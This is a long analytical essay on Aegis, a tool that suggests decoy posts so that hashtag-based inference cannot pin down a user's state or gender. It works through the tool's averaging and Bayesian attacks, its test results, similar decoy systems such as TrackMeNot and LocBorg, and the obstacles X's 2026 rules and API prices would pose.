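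V*(u) = (1 / |T|) × Σ V(t) / |P(t)|, summed over every topic t in T

T is the set of topics that user u has posted about, and |T| is the number of those topics. P(t) is the set of all public posts on topic t. V(t) is the number of those posts that come from each state, gender and so on, and dividing by |P(t)| turns these counts into shares. The result, V*(u), is the attacker's estimate for the user.

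The formula gives every topic the same weight, so a hashtag with 50 posts counts as much as one with 50,000, even though 50 posts are a poor guide to who uses it. Because T is a set, a topic counts only once, however often the user posts about it. Joan could complain about #signalfailure every morning without changing this attacker's estimate, but repeating a decoy wouldn't change it either.

### What counts as hidden

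For each sensitive attribute, the user chooses a number k and a threshold Δ, which is 10 percentage points by default. Aegis calculates the gap δ between the attacker's highest estimate and the k-th highest. If δ is more than Δ, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the attribute has k-attribute-indistinguishability.

Suppose Joan wants to hide New York among three states, so k = 3. She adds the Chicago march from the earlier example to her three original topics, and then a similar topic with 60% of its posters in California, 10% in New York and 10% in Illinois. Assume none of the other 47 states has a large share by itself.

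| Topics posted | New York | California | Illinois | All other states | Gap δ for k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three originals | 43% | 20% | 13% | 23% | 30 points |
| With the Illinois decoy | 35% | 17.5% | 25% | 22.5% | 17.5 points |
| With both decoys | 30% | 26% | 22% | 22% | 8 points |

She needs both decoys for k = 3. The first would have been enough for k = 2, because it left New York exactly 10 points ahead of Illinois.

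Joan is now safe by this definition, but New York still has the largest share, so an attacker who picks the top state would be right. The definition limits how far the top estimate stands out but doesn't require it to be wrong. It doesn't depend on the true value, so a New York user whose decoys had pushed the state down to fifth place would also pass, as long as the top three states were close together.

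Zakhary and colleagues argue that hiding a Californian among three states helps because an advertiser who wants to reach that person has to pay for advertisements in all three. This argument is weaker for an adversary who can easily check three candidates, or for a police force in New York that keeps a list of everyone who might live there.

A larger k also protects less than it seems to if Δ stays the same. The shares add up to 100%, so they shrink as the number of plausible states grows, which makes a 10-point limit on the gap easier to meet. With k = 10, an estimate of 12% for New York and 3% for the tenth state would pass, even though New York is four times as likely. If no state has more than 10%, the test passes for any k. Users may struggle to choose k and Δ. The group suggests a questionnaire that would set k for them, but leaves the details for later work.

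### Other states instead of a larger region

An older way to hide a location is to make it less precise. Instead of asking a map service for the petrol station nearest an address in Stanford, a phone can ask for every petrol station in California and find the nearest one itself. The service then learns only that the user is in California. This works because the phone can discard the answers it doesn't need, but readers of a social network see whatever the user posts.

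Generalising in posts would mean avoiding any topic that points to one city. In the dissertation *From Controlled Data-Center Environments to Open Distributed Environments*, which includes a later account of Aegis, Zakhary (2019) prefers to hide a value among its siblings, other values at the same level. A user in Los Angeles can then keep writing about local topics as long as she also writes about San Francisco and New York City.

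The LocBorg paper adds that people in a larger region may be unlike the user. If a program suggested whatever was popular in the area around an activist who campaigns under #NoBanNoWall, it might suggest #BuildTheWall. LocBorg instead looks for distant places where people like the activist live.

Hiding a city does not necessarily hide the state. Two of the three cities in Zakhary's example are in California, so an attacker who finds all three equally likely would still see a two-in-three chance that the user is in California. A user who wants to hide both could replace San Francisco with Chicago, which would make the three states equally likely too.

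### Why Aegis needs a tree

The simplest way to find decoys for Joan would be to sort every topic by state and take some from the lists for other states. Aegis links a topic to a state if that state's share of the topic's posters is more than Δ above every other state's. For example, it would link a topic with 60% of its posters in New York and 20% in Illinois to New York, but it wouldn't link #Trump to any state because people discuss it everywhere.

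Zakhary and colleagues call this proposal "simple but incorrect", because the list for Texas includes #BuildTheWall, the topic that would make Joan seem to have changed sides.

Aegis therefore sorts topics by the public attributes first. It builds a tree with the public attributes on the upper levels and the sensitive ones at the bottom. For Joan, the steps could be:

1. **Party.** Topics that mainly Democrats post about go down one branch and topics that mainly Republicans post about go down another. #BuildTheWall would probably leave Joan's part of the tree here.
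2. **Ethnicity and gender.** The program divides the Democratic topics by ethnicity, and then divides each group by gender. The order of the public attributes makes no difference to the method.
3. **State.** Under "Democrat, White, woman", the program sorts the remaining topics by state. New York is Joan's own leaf, and the leaves beside it hold the topics she can use as decoys.

A topic that is not clearly linked to one value stays higher up in the tree. Users with different priorities get different trees. For a White man in California who wants to hide his gender, Aegis puts ethnicity at the top, then state, then gender. When he posts #gowarriors to support his basketball team, Aegis suggests topics linked to White women in California, including #womenintech and #organicfood.

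LocBorg would describe the user's community and each topic's community as vectors, without using a tree, and compare them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It would then suggest the most similar topics from other locations. It could instead look for topics similar to the one the user is currently posting about, which might work better for someone with several unrelated interests.

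The tree guarantees only that people with the same public attributes as the user post about the suggested topics. Zakhary and colleagues write that it "guarantees" that suggestions fit the user's public persona, but a basketball fan may have nothing to say about organic food, and his followers may not want to read about it. Joan's followers care about immigration, and many topics that White Democratic women in Illinois discuss have nothing to do with it. She can reject those because she picks from a list that Aegis offers.

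The tree can also only separate topics by the attributes it contains. The tree Zakhary and colleagues built for their experiments had levels for gender, ethnicity and state. It had no level for politics, so it could not have used party to keep #BuildTheWall away from Joan. If mainly White women in Texas had posted the hashtag, it would have been on a leaf beside hers.

None of these statistics record what people say about a topic. Joan could use #BuildTheWall as a decoy in posts that oppose the wall, because the averaging attacker counts only the hashtag. Her followers would have no reason to complain, but a person or a language model that read the posts would not mistake her for a supporter in Texas.

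### From draft to published post

One of Aegis's two parts continuously analyses a sample of Twitter's public posts, stores each topic's distribution on the user's machine, and keeps the tree up to date. To hide Joan among three states, for example, it needs only the branch for White Democratic women and the leaves for New York and two other states.

The other part handles her posts:

1. Joan writes a post and submits it to Aegis instead of Twitter.
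2. Aegis looks up the post's topics and runs the averaging attack on them. If the gap is within Δ, the post needs no decoys.
3. If the gap is too large, Aegis looks for topics on the leaves for the other states. It keeps those that would reduce the gap and shows them to her.
4. Joan picks some of the topics and writes the decoy posts herself.
5. Aegis runs the attack again on the original post and the decoys together. If the gap is still too large, it suggests more topics.
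6. Aegis puts the whole batch in a queue and publishes the posts in random order at random times.

Unlike the Privacy Cyborg of Georgiou and colleagues, Aegis analyses the topics locally, so Joan doesn't have to trust an outside server's statistics. She does have to enter her real state so that the program can hide it.

The simulated attack determines when Joan has written enough decoys, so her protection depends on real attackers using a similar method. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, tested this with another program that simulates an inference and adds records to mislead it. It added searches to the activity logs of sixteen synthetic people, at hours chosen to disguise when they usually woke up and went to bed. With about 14 added searches per person, the estimator it targeted gave 11 correct answers out of 32, down from 21. When the same number of searches were added at random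 times, the estimator still gave 20 correct answers.

A second estimator, which the program had not simulated, went from 16 correct answers to 18. It used the median hour, while the first used the most common hour. Al Ameen explains that an addition that changes the most common hour can pull the median towards the true value. The rise from 16 to 18 means little by itself, because the test used two small sets of questions about invented people, but the second estimator clearly did not lose accuracy as the first did.

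The same problem appears in Joan's example. After her two decoys, the averaging attacker gives New York 30%, California 26% and Illinois 22%. A Bayesian attacker who uses the population shares from the earlier example (6%, 12% and 4%) would give New York and Illinois 49% each and California only 2%. Joan chose k = 3, but this attacker would find only about two states plausible.

### The timing attack and the daily queue

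An attacker who can tell the decoys from the original posts can discard the decoys and average the rest. The LocBorg paper describes two ways that carelessly chosen decoys would help an attacker, and both explain parts of the final design.

The first is timing. Suppose Joan complains about her train and then immediately publishes a post about Chicago and another about California. If she does this every time, an attacker will notice that her posts come in groups and that the first one in each group is about New York. The attacker can then recover her original timeline by removing all but the first post in each group.

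LocBorg therefore holds the day's posts in a queue and publishes them one at a time, in random order and at random intervals over a day. Aegis uses a similar queue. The order then no longer reveals which posts are the originals. The random times also hide the hours when she wrote the posts, which might otherwise suggest a time zone.

Joan loses control over when her posts appear. A complaint about a train delay might appear hours after the trains are running again, and a call to join a protest might appear after it has ended. Zakhary and colleagues don't discuss this drawback, which an activist who posts from live events could find harder to accept than the extra writing.

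### The statistical attack and the fixed set

The other danger is choosing new decoy locations each time. In the LocBorg example, a user in location L writes three posts linked to L. For each post, the program adds three decoys, all linked to places it has not used before. In each group of four, L looks no more likely than the other places. Over all twelve posts, however, L appears three times and each of the nine decoy locations appears once. If every post were linked to just one place, the attacker would assign L a 25% probability and each of the others about 8%.

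The attack also works for k = 2. Suppose a Californian has two batches of posts, each containing an original post and its decoys, and both batches have the same number of topics. The program hides California with Illinois in the first batch and with New York in the second.

| | California | Illinois | New York | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 45% | 45% | 0% | 10% |
| Second batch | 45% | 0% | 45% | 10% |
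| Both batches | 45% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 10% |

Each batch is balanced, with a gap of zero, but together they have a gap of 22.5 points, and California is twice as likely as either of the other states. The gap would widen with more batches if each used a new decoy state. After ten batches, California would still have 45% and each decoy state 4.5%. A user who picked decoys by hand, taking whatever out-of-state topic looked interesting that day, would make the same mistake.

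LocBorg chooses the decoy locations once and keeps them. In its example, it hides California among Montana, Texas and Illinois. For every post linked to California, it suggests at least three decoy topics, with at least one from each of the other states. Aegis also keeps a fixed set of k−1 other values, but it lets the user stop posting decoys as soon as the gap is within Δ.

Aegis chooses the states with the most users who share her public persona. Zakhary explains in the dissertation that this makes it easier to find enough suitable topics, because a state with few White Democratic women may have few topics that they dominate.

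An attacker can also use the rule to identify some users' real states. Suppose the three states with the most White Democratic women are California, New York and Illinois. With k = 3, Aegis hides a user from any of these states among all three, but it hides a user from Vermont among Vermont, California and New York. An attacker who knows the rule and sees those last three states at the top can work out that the user is from Vermont, because Aegis would never pick Vermont as a decoy. This does not affect Joan, who lives in a large state, but users in most other states would be exposed.

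Dividing the states into groups of k in advance would remove the clue. Everyone in Vermont's group would use the same set, so the set would not reveal which state was the user's real one. But some groups would consist of small states, which would make it harder for Aegis to suggest topics.

### Whether safe batches add up to a safe timeline

Aegis checks each new post and its decoys as one batch. Zakhary and colleagues reason that if every batch meets the privacy target, the whole timeline will too. This is true if the same k states have the k highest shares in every batch and no topic appears in more than one batch, but not in general, as the two batches in the table show.

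To see why, take any two of the k states, i and j. Let p₁(i) be the share of state i in the first batch, and let w₁ be the first batch's share of all the topics the user has posted about. The difference between the two states over the whole timeline is:

p(i) − p(j) = w₁ × [p₁(i) − p₁(j)] + … + wₙ × [pₙ(i) − pₙ(j)]

This is a weighted average of the differences in the separate batches. Every batch meets the target, so each difference is at most Δ, and so is their average. In every batch, a state outside the set has no larger share than any state inside it, so the same is true of the averaged shares. The same k states therefore still have the largest shares, and those shares differ by at most Δ.

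The total is often better balanced than the individual batches. If one batch gives California 50% and Illinois 42%, and another of the same size gives them 44% and 50%, the gaps are 8 and 6 points. Together, the two batches give California 47% and Illinois 46%, a gap of 1 point.

A fixed set of decoy states does not ensure that both conditions hold, because posts that need no decoys can break the first. Suppose Joan has chosen k = 2 and posts about two topics. One has 30% of its posters in New York, 25% in California and 5% in Texas. The other has 30% in New York, 25% in Texas and 5% in California. Aegis lets both through because each has a gap of only 5 points between its top two states. But their average is 30% for New York and 15% for each of the other two states, a gap of 15 points, so several posts together can reveal her state even if none would alone.

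Reusing a decoy breaks the second condition. Suppose a Californian posts about three topics, each with 60% of its posters in California and 30% in Illinois, and balances each with the same decoy, which has 30% in California and 60% in Illinois. Every batch averages 45% for each state. But the averaging attacker counts each topic once, and so averages three topics that favour California with only one that favours Illinois. The result is 52.5% for California and 37.5% for Illinois, again a gap of 15 points. This could easily happen, because a user who finds a decoy topic she likes will want to reuse it.

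Aegis could avoid both failures by running the simulated attack on a user's whole timeline each time she posts. This could also save her some work, because if her recent posts already pointed towards Illinois, she could complain about a New York train without adding a decoy post.

### What the attacker must not know

Aegis assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the target beyond her public posts. So Joan has to keep geotagging off, hide her internet address, and avoid having another profile that names her state and that an attacker can connect to this one.

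Platforms can break this assumption without asking the user. For example, X began to roll out country labels on 21 November 2025, although users can choose to display a wider region, as Human Rights Watch (2025) reported. X warns that recent travel can affect the label, according to Axios (2025). The label doesn't give a state, so it would not help anyone find Joan within the United States. But a user who had spent months hiding Canada among three countries could lose that protection when the label appeared, unless she switched to a region that included the other two.

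Aegis also assumes that an attacker can't recognise decoys from the way they are written, so Joan has to write them in her own style. Otherwise, software that identifies authors by their style might detect two kinds of prose in her timeline. Zakhary and colleagues recognise that the extra writing may put people off, and suggest that a later version could use a language model to learn the user's style and draft the posts for her to edit.

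The account has to be new as well, since an attacker could otherwise use the posts from before the decoys began.

Both papers leave out the friend graph, the network of accounts that a user follows and that follow her. If most of Joan's friends live in New York City, she probably does too, whatever hashtags she posts. Zakhary and colleagues propose a similar defence for a future version of Aegis, which would suggest accounts to follow that share her persona but belong to people in other states. Users of the program could also follow one another to gain followers in several places. Joan could follow more people in Illinois, but it would be harder to stop her neighbours from following her.

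## What the Aegis tests measured

Zakhary and colleagues tested Aegis by counting the decoys a user needed to meet the privacy target. The number ranged from zero to four, depending on how revealing the original post was. This count shows how much extra writing Aegis requires, but it is weaker evidence that Aegis would hide anyone, because the tests used the same averaging attacker that Aegis simulates when it picks the decoys.

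### The Twitter sample and the guesses behind it

The data came from a public stream that gave developers a random 1% of all tweets. Zakhary and colleagues extracted 2,126,791 topics from the 2017 stream. They sorted these by two genders, five ethnic groups and 50 states, which makes 500 combinations that the paper calls personas.

The locations came from 6,864,300 geotagged posts, 15% of them from California. This was an average of about three posts per topic, so most topics must have had far too few to show how their posters were spread over 50 states. Even #cowboys, a well-known topic, appeared only 797 times in the sample, or fewer than two posts for each persona.

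Software guessed each poster's gender and ethnicity from their language. The Aegis paper credits both guesses to models from a 2013 paper by Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*. That title does not mention ethnicity, and the Aegis paper does not explain how the models guessed it or report how often either guess was right. Its only check is that men wrote 66% of the tweets by its count, which agrees with published figures for Twitter. That total could be right even if the software misjudged many individuals, as long as the errors cancelled out.

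Some of the results look doubtful. According to the paper, White women in California were the most frequent posters of #teen and #hot, which had more than 7,000 posts each. Advertisers and automated accounts probably wrote many of these posts, and the paper does not describe any step for removing them.

### One decoy for some topics, four for others

The group graded topics by the gap between the highest share and the k-th highest. A gap of up to 10 percentage points is "negligible", 10 to 20 is "weak", 20 to 30 is "mild", and anything larger is "strong". For example, the persona that posted most about #2a, the Second Amendment, wrote 14.03% of the posts, and the third-highest wrote 3.45%. With k = 3 the gap is 10.6 points, so #2a is a weak topic. The paper's example of a strong topic, #Disney, has a gap of 27.7 points, which is only mild on this scale.

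A user who writes about a negligible topic needs no decoys when Δ is 10 points, so the tests covered the other grades. Each trial began with a simulated new account and one revealing topic. The program then added its suggestions one at a time.

| Attribute to hide | k | Topics tested | Decoys needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 3 | 4,707 weak | 1 |
| State | 3 | 1,106 strong | 4 |
| State | 7 | 621 strong | More than 5 |
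| Gender | 2 | 40 strong | 3 |

The group also tested 1,984 mild topics for location. The 621 strong topics again needed four decoys when k was 3. It makes sense that k = 7 needs more than five decoys, because there are six other states to raise, and five decoys that each point to one state would leave at least one without a decoy.

The researchers averaged the gaps for all the topics in a grade and looked for the point at which that average fell below 10. Because this was an average, some of the 1,106 strong topics probably still had gaps above the threshold after four decoys, but the paper does not report how many.

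A stricter threshold requires more decoys. For weak topics, one decoy brought the average gap under 10 points, but it took four decoys to reach 5 points and five decoys to reach 4 points.

When Aegis's decoys hid location, the averaging attacker's estimates of gender and ethnicity, which the user wanted to keep public, barely changed on average. The same was true of location and ethnicity when the decoys hid gender. So the tree works for the attributes it sorts by. But the location trials used only four personas: White men and White women in California and Texas. These were among the most prominent personas in the data, so Aegis had plenty of topics to suggest. A Native American woman in Vermont might have few topics on her leaf or neighboring leaves.

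### A timeline that is 80% decoys

With four decoys for each original post, 80% of a timeline is decoys. If Joan writes ten strongly revealing posts a week, she also has to write forty decoys, and her followers will see them whether or not they care about the subjects. The share of decoys is half for weak topics and three quarters for strong gender topics.

Few people would write only about strong topics, so these figures are an upper range for k = 3. The group did not measure how many of a typical user's posts are negligible, weak, mild or strong, which they would need to know to estimate the usual number of decoys. A real timeline might also need fewer decoys because some of its original posts already offset others, or more because safe batches do not always add up to a safe timeline. The trials can't show which effect is larger, since each one stopped after a single original topic and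 its decoys.

Joan could save effort by putting all four decoy hashtags in one post, because the averaging attacker counts topics regardless of how many posts they appear in. But the combined post would look strange to her followers, even though each hashtag would be passable in its own post.

### A basketball fan's four hashtags

The paper's most detailed example is a Californian basketball fan who wants to hide his gender. After he posts #gowarriors from a new account, the averaging attacker's estimate for "male" is 43 points higher than for "female". Adding #womenintech cuts the gap to 19 points, then #organicfood cuts it to 11 and #bodybuilding to 7. The paper counts his gender as hidden because the gap is now below 10 points.

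The paper does not state how strongly each decoy leans towards women, but the averaging formula makes it possible to work this out. If d₁ is the male lead in the first topic, d₂ the lead in the second, and so on, then the gap after n topics is (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n. The leads are therefore:

- #gowarriors: 43
- #womenintech: 2 × 19 − 43 = −5
- #organicfood: 3 × 11 − 2 × 19 = −5
- #bodybuilding: 4 × 7 − 3 × 11 = −5

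Men wrote 71.5% of the posts about #gowarriors, and women wrote about 52.5% of the posts about each decoy. That lean is surprisingly small for #womenintech, and it is too small for Aegis's own rule, which puts a topic on the female branch only if women lead by more than 10 points. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because even in the worst case women would lead by no more than 8.5 points on any decoy. The prototype may have combined topics differently from the published formula, for example by pooling all the posts, which would give busy topics more weight. The calculations below use the published formula.

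If the decoys are so close to even, they must work mainly by dilution. Three topics with equal numbers of posts by men and women would have cut the gap from 43 points to 43 / 4 = 10.75, and a fourth would have cut it to 8.6. In the paper's example the gap fell by 36 points, of which less than 4 came from the decoys' lean towards women, so finding topics linked to the other gender saved this user one post.

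The location results show signs of the same effect. For strong topics, the first decoy reduced the average gap by 49.8%, and any topic with equal shares in every state would have reduced it by 50%. For weak topics, it reduced the gap by only 26.5%, perhaps because many decoys leaned towards their own state more strongly than the original topic leaned towards the user's. A comparison with randomly chosen topics would have shown how much the careful selection contributes. Al Ameen's test with random searches is no substitute, because its estimator used the most common hour rather than an average, so dilution could not help in the same way.

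### The same evidence, multiplied

Dilution does not work on a Bayesian attacker, who multiplies the evidence from each topic. Suppose men and women write equally many posts overall. The odds that the fan is male are then the product of the male-to-female ratios for his four topics:

(71.5 / 28.5) × (47.5 / 52.5)³ = 2.51 × 0.74 = 1.86

Odds of 1.86 to 1 are a probability of 1.86 / 2.86, or 65%. The gap between the probabilities of male and female is therefore 30 points, three times the 10-point threshold. With #gowarriors alone, this attacker's estimate was 71.5%, so the three decoys lowered it by less than seven points. It would take eight decoys like these to bring the gap within the threshold.

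But men wrote 66% of the posts in the group's data. With that base rate, the odds before any evidence are 66 / 34 = 1.94, and a topic is evidence for "male" only if its ratio is higher than that. The attacker divides each topic's ratio by 1.94 and multiplies the results by the starting odds:

1.94 × (2.51 / 1.94) × (0.905 / 1.94)³ = 0.25

The probability that the fan is male is now 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The published gaps and the 66% are rounded to whole numbers, which could shift either answer, 65% or 20%, by at most about two percentage points.

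| Topics posted so far | Averaging attacker | Bayesian, men write 50% of posts | Bayesian, men write 66% of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| #gowarriors | 71.5% male | 71.5% male | 71.5% male |
| With #womenintech | 59.5% | 69% | 54% |
| With #organicfood | 55.5% | 67% | 35% |
| With #bodybuilding | 53.5% | 65% | 20% |

In the last column, one decoy would have been enough, since the gap after #womenintech is 8 points. Aegis suggests two more because its own attacker's estimate still has a gap, and these push the estimate in the last column far to the other side.

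Zakhary and colleagues write that the goal is to make the two genders indistinguishable, not to swap them, and that the example would work equally well for a woman. The result may look good for the man in the example, since the attacker is now fairly confident and wrong. But if a woman posted the same four hashtags, the attacker would be 80% sure that she was a woman, while Aegis would show her as hidden.

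To an averaging attacker, a topic is neutral if half its posters are men, and adding one always narrows the gap. A Bayesian attacker instead compares each topic with the platform as a whole, so adding a topic changes nothing only if it has the same mix of men and women as the platform. On a platform where men write 66% of the posts, women favour a topic that has equal numbers of men and women, so posting on it suggests that the user is a woman. Ten such topics would give the averaging attacker a gap of zero, but would make a naive Bayes attacker more than 99% sure that the user was a woman. Naive Bayes tends to be overconfident, so that figure is too high if the topics overlap, but each post still shifts the estimate in the same direction. A woman who keeps meeting Aegis's target for months may therefore be giving a Bayesian attacker more and more evidence of her gender.

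Aegis could also simulate a Bayesian attacker and suggest only topics that work against both attackers. This would be hard because the user's topics would have to average 50% male for one attacker and resemble the platform's overall mix for the other. Aegis would also need the attacker's base rate. In the fan's case, changing it from 50% to 66% changes the answer from "probably male" to "probably female".

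### No users, no second attacker

The trials were simulations with thousands of topics and no human users, so they don't show how often people would accept a suggestion or how many decoys they would write before giving up. Nobody surveyed followers either. The evidence that the public persona survived is that two averages stayed about the same. Those averages would also stay the same if a campaigner against immigration policy spent four posts in five on recipes that White women liked.

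Aegis also used the same topic distributions to choose the decoys and to score them. An attacker with another sample of tweets, or better software for guessing gender, would get different distributions, and the decoys might no longer look balanced. The differences could be large for a topic like #cowboys, which has only 797 posts for 500 personas. The researchers could have checked this with little extra work by choosing decoys using the first half of the 2017 data and running the attack on the second half.

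A harder test would use people whose home state is known from geotags and give their timelines, with and without decoys, to a classifier that Aegis had never simulated. Tagvisor's random forest was available, and it might have learned that people who post both #signalfailure and #rentstrike live in New York, whatever else they post. No test included an attacker who knew that the target used Aegis and tried to separate the decoys from the originals, even though the queue and the rule about writing style are meant to stop such an attacker.

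The figures of one, three and four decoys are best taken as the number needed to satisfy one formula. The method does satisfy that formula, and with fewer decoys than one might expect for hiding a state. The tests don't show how well it works against anything else.

### Running Aegis on X in 2026

The prototype depended on free access to the 1% sample. X now lists the 1% and 10% samples as enterprise-only products, and developers must set up an account with its sales team to get either.

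Everyone else pays for each post. Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that the change came in April 2026 and that developers previously chose between flat rates of $200 and $5,000. According to its price list, X charges half a cent for each post a program reads. It caps these plans at 3 million posts a month, which would cost $15,000. Buying as many geotagged posts as the group had for 2017 would cost about $34,000 and take three months, even if a buyer could avoid paying for posts without a location.

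These prices are a bigger problem for the defence than for the attack. An attacker interested only in Joan needs statistics just for the topics she has used. For 100 topics, 1,000 posts on each would cost $500, or several times that if most of the posts lack a location. Aegis has to find suitable topics that she has not used yet, which requires a broad sample. Users could share the cost by relying on one server that buys the data and distributes the statistics, but they would then have to trust the server, as users of Privacy Cyborg did.

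The tree might break X's rules. X forbids developers from inferring a user's political affiliation or ethnic origin from its data, though it allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data. Aegis keeps only totals for each topic, but it gets them by guessing each poster's ethnicity. A tree with only gender and home state would be safer, because X's list of forbidden inferences includes neither, but it would be much less useful to Joan, who needs a level for party.

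The same page prohibits surveillance, profiling of individuals, and the tracking of activist groups, which covers most of the people Joan is worried about. But an adversary can ignore the rules and collect posts without permission. X's guide for developers threatens a permanent ban for scraping, but a ban would matter less to an adversary with a disposable account than to Joan, whose followers know hers. Zakhary and colleagues imagined Aegis as a browser extension, and the guide also bars extensions from automating the website. The queue would therefore have to publish through X's official interface, where each post costs a cent and a half. An original and four decoys would cost 7.5 cents, or more if any of them contained a link.

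Decoys could also look like spam. X's manipulation policy, *Authenticity* (2025), bans posting "with excessive, unrelated hashtags in a single post or across multiple posts" and using popular hashtags to manipulate a conversation or drive traffic to an account. A decoy post that discusses a march in Chicago and uses the march's hashtag seems to comply. A post about a late train with four decoy hashtags would not. The phrase "across multiple posts" is less clear. An automated filter might flag an account that moves between immigration, organic food and bodybuilding, because it can't detect the user's motive.

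The penalties include removing posts from search results and recommendations, locking the account, and suspending it. Under X's *About rules and best practices with account behaviors*, an account may also be suspended for adding unrelated posts to a trend to get attention. Joan's purpose is nearly the opposite, but she would have to explain it in an appeal. Even the mildest penalty would hurt her as a campaigner, because she relies on strangers finding her through #NoBanNoWall.

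X's country labels complicate the advice to hide one's internet address. X says it infers the country from an account's "aggregated IP addresses", according to Social Media Today. Users cannot turn the label off. Joan uses Tor, which routes her traffic through relays in other countries, so X might label her account as German or Dutch.

If X detects that she is disguising her address, it may add a notice that the location could be wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that this notice appears on the accounts of some people who use a virtual private network, which hides a user's address much as Tor does, and of others whose internet provider routes their traffic through a proxy without their knowledge. In *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), Human Rights Watch objects that such warnings could put journalists and activists at greater risk.

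A wrong country label could harm Joan more than a notice would. When the labels first appeared, Axios highlighted an account that promised inside information on Tom Homan, the Trump administration's "border czar", but seemed to be run from Eastern Europe. Readers who have learned to look for such mismatches may mistake a critic of US immigration policy with a German label for an impostor. Some may never see her posts, because TechyGeeksHome now explains how to automatically hide every account from a chosen country.

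## Other systems that add false signals, and attempts to filter them out

An attacker who can tell which of Joan's posts are decoys can delete them and average the rest, which raises the figure for New York from 30% back to 43%. The Aegis tests did not include such an attacker, so the best evidence comes from web search, where researchers have attacked a similar defence.

### TrackMeNot and the search engine

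TrackMeNot is a browser extension that sends decoy searches in the background. It appeared in 2006, after AOL released the searches of about 650,000 people with numbers in place of names. The *New York Times* identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people named Arnold.

The extension starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches. It sends one at random about ten times an hour and sometimes clicks on a result. It gradually replaces the phrases with others from the results pages, so no two users end up with the same list. Viejo's (2014) slides on private web search include a log with the decoys "meet genius sochi opening", "stripped business" and "snipers". These look like scraps of headlines, and few people would search for "stripped business". Viejo says that grammar and meaning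 give such decoys away.

In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010), Peddinti and Saxena measured how well a search engine could filter out the decoy searches sent by TrackMeNot, a browser extension. They picked 60 people from the AOL search records and replayed a month of each person's searches in a browser running TrackMeNot. For each person, they trained classifiers on the previous two months of that person's searches and on a week of decoys from another copy of the extension. On average, the classifiers found 48.88% of the real searches and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones.

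The second figure matters because there are so many decoys. If someone made 30 real searches in a month while TrackMeNot sent 7,200 decoys, the attack would pick out about 15 of the real searches and only one or two decoys, so nearly all of its picks would be real.

The 48.88% figure somewhat overstates what an attacker could achieve. It averages the best results from three classifiers, and a search engine's operator would not know in advance which one would do best. Results also varied widely, from under 10% for some people to 100% for others.

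Wording gave the decoys away far more than timing did. In a preliminary test on two people, a random forest given only the words identified 93% and 87% of their real searches. Given only the dates and times, it identified 14% and less than 1%. Peddinti and Saxena therefore left out the dates and times. Without dates, the classifiers could not have used the fact that some people searched only at weekends, though Peddinti and Saxena suggest that these people were easy to expose because any weekday search had to be a decoy. The classifiers also did almost equally well on people who searched throughout the week.

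Sending more decoys did not help. For one user, logistic regression found 56.25% of the real searches whether TrackMeNot sent ten decoys a minute or one every two minutes. But the attack depended on having the target's own search history, as classifiers trained on someone else's searches found none of the target's.

### Grouping searches by meaning

An attacker without that history can look for groups of related searches. *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan, 2012) scored how closely each pair of searches was related in meaning, sorted the searches into groups, and labelled the largest group as real. This works because people often search several times on one subject, while TrackMeNot jumps between subjects.

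| Searches in the set | Labelled searches that were real | Real searches found |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 100% | 15% |
| 131 | 100% | 25% |
| 305 | 87% | 19% |
| 600 | 12.5% | 7% |

In the two smallest sets, which each covered one day, everything the attack labelled as real was real, but it missed most of the real searches. The larger sets covered several days, and in that time TrackMeNot sent enough phrases from the same news sources for the decoys to form groups of their own. In the largest set, most of the searches the attack labelled as real were decoys. These results are rough because there were only a few volunteers, but the explanation for the decline is plausible.

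TrackMeNot's developers had already redesigned it. According to *TrackMeNot* (2011), the new version modelled how people phrase searches, stopped clicks and cookies from revealing the extension, and evaded the methods search engines then used to detect bots. A follow-up by Peddinti and Saxena, *Web search query privacy*, still concluded that ordinary machine learning could defeat it. The extension has had no updates since November 2019, as *The search engine deceiver* (2025) notes, although it still runs on Firefox.

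### Decoys close to the user's real interests

In 2012, Viejo's group proposed adding fake messages to a social network account on subjects related to the user's own, to make the decoys harder to detect by their meaning. Viejo's slides explain the same idea for searches. The program looks up the real search in a web directory that arranges subjects as a tree, and takes a decoy from a nearby branch. For example, it might send "carrots" along with "tomato", because the directory lists both under vegetable soups. The user decides how far apart the real search and the decoy can be.

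A 2013 version takes the user's general interests from Twitter. Suppose three quarters of a woman's tweets are about science and the rest are about business. She searches for the footballer Leo Messi, and the search engine's profile of her is now entirely sport. The program calculates that science is the most under-represented subject and searches for "climate change", which makes the profile half science and half sport. This is meant to let the search engine learn her broad interests, which help it personalise results, while hiding the details.

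Decoys that are closer to the truth are harder to filter, but they hide less. An attacker who can't tell "carrots" from "tomato" still learns that the user is interested in vegetable soup. Aegis is designed to avoid this trade-off by matching only the public attributes, which works for Joan's march in Chicago. A plausible Illinois counterpart to her complaints about trains is harder to find, because she has no reason to care about trains in Chicago.

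### Which clues would work on Joan's posts

Wording is the best clue for spotting TrackMeNot's fake queries, but it should be much less useful against decoys that Joan writes herself, because she won't post phrases like "stripped business". Her decoys about the march may still lack first-hand detail, since she was on the late train and wasn't there.

An attacker could still pick out Joan's decoys by their meaning. She posts repeatedly about her trains and her rent, so if every decoy is about something new, the decoys will look as scattered as a day of TrackMeNot searches. She could follow a few Chicago stories over time so that her decoys form groups too. But the averaging attacker counts each topic only once, so she would need different hashtags for the same story.

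The tree gives an attacker another clue, because Aegis takes all of Joan's decoys from topics that White Democratic women post about, while her real interests can be anything. If her New York topics include trains, a hockey team and a broken lift, but her Illinois topics all match her persona, an attacker could guess which ones the software chose.

Readers' replies may also help the attacker identify decoy posts. For example, a friend might reply to Joan's Chicago post by asking when she moved. Decoy searches don't have this problem because nobody replies to them.

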